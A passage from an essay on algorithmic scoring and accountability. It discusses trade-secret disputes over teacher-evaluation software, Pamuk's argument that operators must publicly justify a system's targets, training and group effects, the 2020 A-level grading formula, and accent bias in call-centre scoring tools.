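Trade secrets are the second reason. The Houston district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but not that the district could dismiss people based on them. It said the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The Court of Justice instead chose to have a regulator or court see the secret and decide what to pass on. The Texan approach protects a teacher's job, but the teacher still does not learn whether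 the score was right. The European approach can provide that answer if the regulator or court has the expertise to understand what it receives.

Suppliers can often disclose useful information without revealing valuable secrets. For example, a supplier can say, without publishing the weights, that its empathy score counts phrases, interruptions and silence. An agent then knows enough to dispute the choice of measure.

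The third reason is cost, as the Houston district's answer about recalculation shows most clearly. Smith was troubled that cost should come before accuracy, but worried more that one wrong score could alter all the others. Some call-scoring tools have the same weakness. NICE's points depend on how a call ranks against every other call, so an agent can't verify a percentage without everyone else's results. The cost comes from the decision to rank people. With a fixed formula, a reviewer can correct one call in a few minutes without changing the other scores.

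### Why explaining each score may not be enough

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues in *Beyond Transparency* that even good explanations of individual results leave the most important choices unexamined. The paper is about governments, and it begins with explanations of what a person would have to change to get a different result. These help people reach their goals, but they also give the system's operators power over them. For example, a child-protection algorithm might tell parents they could keep their child if they moved house or gave up alcohol. With so much at stake, the parents would probably comply without knowing whether the advice made sense or why the software had picked those changes out of many possible ones.

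Pamuk sees a different drawback in full technical disclosure. Few people can interpret it, so the public comes to depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about the tool it uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect, publishing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations. One evaluation found no significant racial bias, while other researchers found disparities that staff had reduced by mistrusting the tool. Experts have not settled the matter, and Pamuk complains that officials have never publicly defended the trade-offs they made.

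Pamuk distinguishes five things that an organisation might have to justify:

1. the result in one person's case
2. the rule that produced it
3. the target that the system pursues
4. how, and how well, its developers trained it for that target
5. its effects on different groups of people

Most explanations cover only the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three in public, using values that citizens can debate, and to face consequences if the defence fails. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost supports the argument, because its fault was in the choice of target and was visible in the effects on different groups.

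Pamuk's main example of success is the public response to the formula that set British students' A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams. The formula used teachers' rankings, past results and each school's record. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The government said it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the usual distribution of grades. The public could then connect the unfair pattern with a choice particular officials had made, and two senior officials resigned after protests. The formula broke no law, so a court might have helped as little as the Houston court did on the validity of EVAAS.

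It is hard to tell how much the government's explanation contributed to the outcry. Hundreds of thousands of students got their grades at the same time and could compare them, so they might have protested anyway. Scores at work usually arrive one at a time, and agents may never see a colleague's. For staff to see a pattern across their scores, an employer would have to publish it or give them a way to put it together themselves.

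Individual explanations are also more useful for public debate than Pamuk suggests. One of Pamuk's examples is a US government tool that searches foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorism. As Pamuk warns, telling students which phrases lost them their visas would teach others to keep quiet. But a collection of those phrases would also be strong evidence of what the government counts as support for terrorism. Drivers could also pool their explanations, because the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give workers a private channel for talking to each other.

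The democratic part of the argument doesn't apply to a private firm, because a firm doesn't act in its employees' name as a government acts in the name of its citizens. But a narrower argument does apply, because the firm chooses the measure, holds all the scores and decides what follows from them, while the agents bear the consequences. It is therefore reasonable to expect the firm to defend those choices to the agents or their union. The directive similarly requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems.

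At a call centre, such a defence would have to include results by group. Suppose the software fails 30 per cent of calls by agents with strong accents and 15 per cent of other calls, while trained listeners fail 15 per cent of both. Every agent who fails receives a breakdown that adds up correctly and shows too few acknowledging phrases. An agent who listens to the call again may find one phrase that the speech recogniser missed, and get one score corrected. Only the firm can compare all the calls and discover that the recogniser is missing phrases from a whole group of its staff. The firm can't leave its supplier to answer for the scores, because the firm chose to use them.
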